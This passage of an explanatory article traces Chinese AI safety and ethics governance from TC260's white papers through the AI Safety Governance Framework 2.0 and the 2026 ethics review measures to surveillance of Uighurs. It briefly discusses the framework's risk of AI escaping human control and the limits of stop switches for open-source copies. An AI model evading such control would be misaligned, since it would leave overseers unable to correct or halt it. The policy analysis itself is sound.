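On 5 January 2021 TC260 issued a practical guideline on preventing ethical risks. It advised those who research, design, manufacture, deploy or use AI, whereas the white papers mainly told standards bodies what to write. SESEC lists four of the dangers that prompted the guideline: harm to social values, violations of individual rights, unfairness, and blurred responsibility. CESI's responsibility principle was meant to solve the last of these. The reports of 2018 and 2019 show that the standards bodies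 had started work on ethical risks earlier, although SESEC took the guideline as a sign that China had now started to attach great importance to them.

The new edition of CESI's own white paper appeared in the same year, alongside SC42's work on a risk assessment standard.

TC260's *人工智能安全标准化白皮书（2023版）* (2023) updated the 2019 white paper and made generative AI the main concern. Its preface lists "online ideological security" (网络意识形态安全) first among three areas of new risk, ahead of data security and personal information. The 2019 preface had no such item. The term covers the danger that a chatbot will produce text the Communist Party considers politically harmful. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules,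 with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024, along with its own English translation. The framework's stated purpose was to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and to build agreement among governments, companies and others. It is a technical document and is not binding.

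The framework matches risks with countermeasures. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes risks in the technology, such as biased training data, and risks in its use, such as deepfakes and help with nuclear or biochemical weapons. The most extreme risk is that AI develops self-awareness and escapes human control. In 2018, CESI had treated self-aware machines as a matter for later decades and proposed no measures to keep them under control.

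Geopolitechs also says that version 1.0 had a third category, "derivative" risks to society and the environment, such as lost jobs and heavy electricity use. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says that version 1.0 had only two categories and that the third was new in 2025. Sheehan and Singer quote a sentence from version 1.0 about AI changing traditional views on employment, fertility and education, so the drafters had already considered some of these social effects. The effects probably got their own category only in version 2.0.

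TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors. The new version covers nearly 30 risks. Sheehan and Singer see the largest changes in how it treats weapons, open-source models and loss of control.

TC260 warns that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It mentions "retrieval-augmented generation", in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. One proposed countermeasure is to keep sensitive material in these fields out of the training data. The model might then contain less information about weapons, but it could still retrieve a dangerous document when a user asks for it. Developers would also need to control what the model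 can look up and which questions it will answer.

Open-source models, which developers publish so that anyone can download and alter them, are a newer subject. Sheehan and Singer call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. A defect in a popular model can spread to every product built on it, and TC260 also fears that criminals will be able to train "malicious models" more easily. The 2018 white paper warned about dangerous AI built without expensive equipment, and published models make this more realistic because they spare criminals most of the cost of training.

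TC260 proposes strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread from these models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Honest companies can learn about a defect from an assessment, but assessment does little to stop someone who downloads a sound model and deliberately retrains it to do harm, unless the assessors test for this before the developer publishes the model and can delay its release.

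A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of human control. TC260 wants people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and it suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These are technical proposals, which CESI's original safety argument lacked. But a stop switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time and controls the computers running the system. The developer of an open-source model cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates because it brings existential risks into policy.

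Version 2.0 also has a scheme that grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how widely. A model that suggests recipes would presumably rank lower than the same model deciding which patients a hospital treats first. TC260 leaves each industry's regulators to adapt the scheme. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classification and grading. The scheme extends the 2019 idea of a catalogue of dangerous AI, since it can also cover products that nobody has yet listed.

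Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators, standards bodies and developers, despite the English translation and the diplomatic language. Their best evidence is that within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and that rules on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a recommended national standard in TC260's field, took effect in November 2025. By then, standards covered more of the concerns raised in 2018, especially where the government already had rules to enforce.

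### Compulsory ethics review

Government ministries issued the binding rules on AI ethics. In early April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies, including the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration, published trial measures on ethics review. The measures apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

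Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do such work must set up ethics committees with experts in AI technology, AI applications, ethics and law. If an organisation has no committee, or its committee is not capable enough, it must use an outside service centre. Before a project starts, its leader must submit a plan covering the algorithms, data sources, expected users, ethical risks and emergency response.

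The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes, or reject it. It considers whether the project benefits people, treats them fairly, stays under control, is transparent, keeps records so that responsibility can be traced, and protects privacy. After approval, the committee must generally review the project again at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work. Low-risk projects can go through a simpler procedure with two reviewers.

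The measures specify who assesses a system and what happens if it fails, at least for projects under development. The 2018 white paper had left both questions open. The measures also require the company ethics committees that Guo had advocated. But the criteria are still questions with no defined threshold for passing. For example, a committee must ask whether a developer has taken steps against bias, but the measures do not specify how large a difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable.

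Standards could supply such numbers, and the measures call for a system of AI ethics standards at the international, national, industry and association levels. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* expects these standards to spring up "like mushrooms". If that happens, the standards bodies will play a large part in deciding what the review means in practice.

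Three kinds of project need a further review by experts whom a ministry or provincial authority organises:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

A committee must check these projects again at least every six months. The expert review may not be needed, however, if the system already falls under rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes or generative AI that make ethical compliance a condition. For example, a news app's recommendation algorithm can influence public opinion, but it might be exempt because its owner already has to register it. It would still need approval from the company's own committee.

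The measures create no penalties of their own. Officials must use existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so a company that conducts a careless review may face little risk of punishment unless it also breaks one of those laws. The measures also do not specify who should compensate people injured by an approved system. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi, for example, would have better records to use in court but no new right to compensation.

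It is too early to know how strictly the committees will work. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that MIIT began a pilot programme in May 2026 in the provinces and cities that host national pilot zones for AI.

### The ethics guidelines of May 2026

TC260 issued TC260-005, the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, on 19 May 2026. Unlike the review measures, which deal with research and development, the guidelines also cover companies that offer AI services and people who use them. They are voluntary. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* says they collect existing legal requirements and common industry practice without adding new rules, mainly to help smaller companies.

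LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) announced the draft on 17 April, with comments due nine days later, on 26 April. The drafters included CESI, Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, according to *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026).

TC260's own summary, which appears in English in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026), lists six kinds of impact. AI may weaken human control, disrupt public order, make people too dependent on it, increase prejudice and polarization, endanger life, health and basic rights, and put pressure on the environment. Dependence receives more attention than it did in 2018. The guidelines advise users to treat AI as "a tool to assist real life" and not to let it replace contact with other people. CESI's vice president,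 Fan Kefeng, told Jiang and Shi that emotional dependence, lost jobs and responsibility for decisions had become more prominent problems.

The nine principles are human well-being, respect for life, fairness, reasonable control of risk, transparency, privacy, controllability and trustworthiness, "agile co-governance", and shared benefits. The first seven are the seven principles in the ethics review measures, in the same order, so a company that follows the guidelines is also preparing for a compulsory review. The last two resemble principles the Ministry of Science and Technology issued in 2019.

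CESI's 2018 human interests principle appears almost unchanged at the top of TC260's list, while its responsibility principle is no longer listed separately. TC260 includes traceability under transparency and asks developers to make their work traceable, but records alone do not determine who should be held responsible for harm. The 2021 guideline named blurred responsibility as a danger, but the six impacts listed in 2026 do not include it.

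The separate advice for each group is more practical:

| Group | Main advice in TC260-005 |
|---|---|
| Developers | Do not pursue performance scores alone; be cautious; keep systems transparent, controllable and traceable |
| Service providers | Let people opt out; collect as little data as possible; prepare for emergency intervention |
| Users | Use AI sensibly and lawfully; protect themselves |

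A right to opt out could help a loan applicant who wants a person to review the case, provided that opting out does not delay the answer by months. SESEC also mentions guidance on unfair algorithmic pricing, which would cover the overcharging of loyal customers that Guo examined in his book, and guidance on protecting children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

According to SESEC, TC260 puts national interest and social order first and individual well-being after them. One of the principles in TC260's summary has the motto "Life Above All Else", so this ranking is not absolute, but it matters when the government uses AI against individuals.

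### Ethics and state surveillance

MERICS argued in 2021 that China's ethical principles conflicted with the state's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. The clearest evidence came from Xinjiang, where the authorities held at least a million Muslims in detention camps and used AI to help monitor Uighurs and other minorities. Surveillance projects elsewhere in China required software that could detect Uighur faces.

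MERICS reports that Alibaba developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs, that SenseTime was associated with minority-tracking software, and that iFlytek supplied speech recognition that helped police monitor communications in minority languages. All three companies contributed to the 2018 white paper, and Alibaba later worked on Framework 2.0 and TC260-005.

MERICS found genuine concern about ethics among Chinese scholars and officials, and noted that other countries also fail to put principles into practice. In its view, China's leaders see no contradiction between trying to protect the majority from harmful AI and using AI against a minority that they describe as a terrorist threat, because they rank security and stability above privacy and individual rights. CESI's appeal in 2018 to the interests of "most humans" could have been used to justify the same approach.

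The review measures address part of this criticism. Few companies had procedures for applying their principles in 2021, but the law now requires a committee, a written risk assessment and ongoing checks. Fairness is one of the criteria, so a committee could reject software that singles out an ethnic group.

However, it would have to do so against the wishes of an important customer, and the measures give it little outside support. Face recognition that alerts a police officer is probably not "highly autonomous", so it may not need the additional expert review. The review also protects public order. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, describes the review as a check that AI does not endanger lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". A committee could easily conclude that a surveillance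 system supports that order.

The measures also focus on AI developers, so a police force that buys a finished system probably needs no approval to use it. The Ministry of Public Security is not among the ten bodies that issued them. Under Article 35, a ministry's special rules for its own field take precedence if they agree with the spirit of the measures, so the police could have a separate review system.

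Chinese citizens have had some success against other users of surveillance. MERICS describes a man who sued a Hangzhou wildlife park in 2019 for using facial recognition at its entrance, and won. The 2026 measures require organisations and authorities to provide channels for reporting ethical violations, which may help in similar cases. But only the applicant has a right to appeal against a committee's decision, so the people an approved system will watch have no such right.
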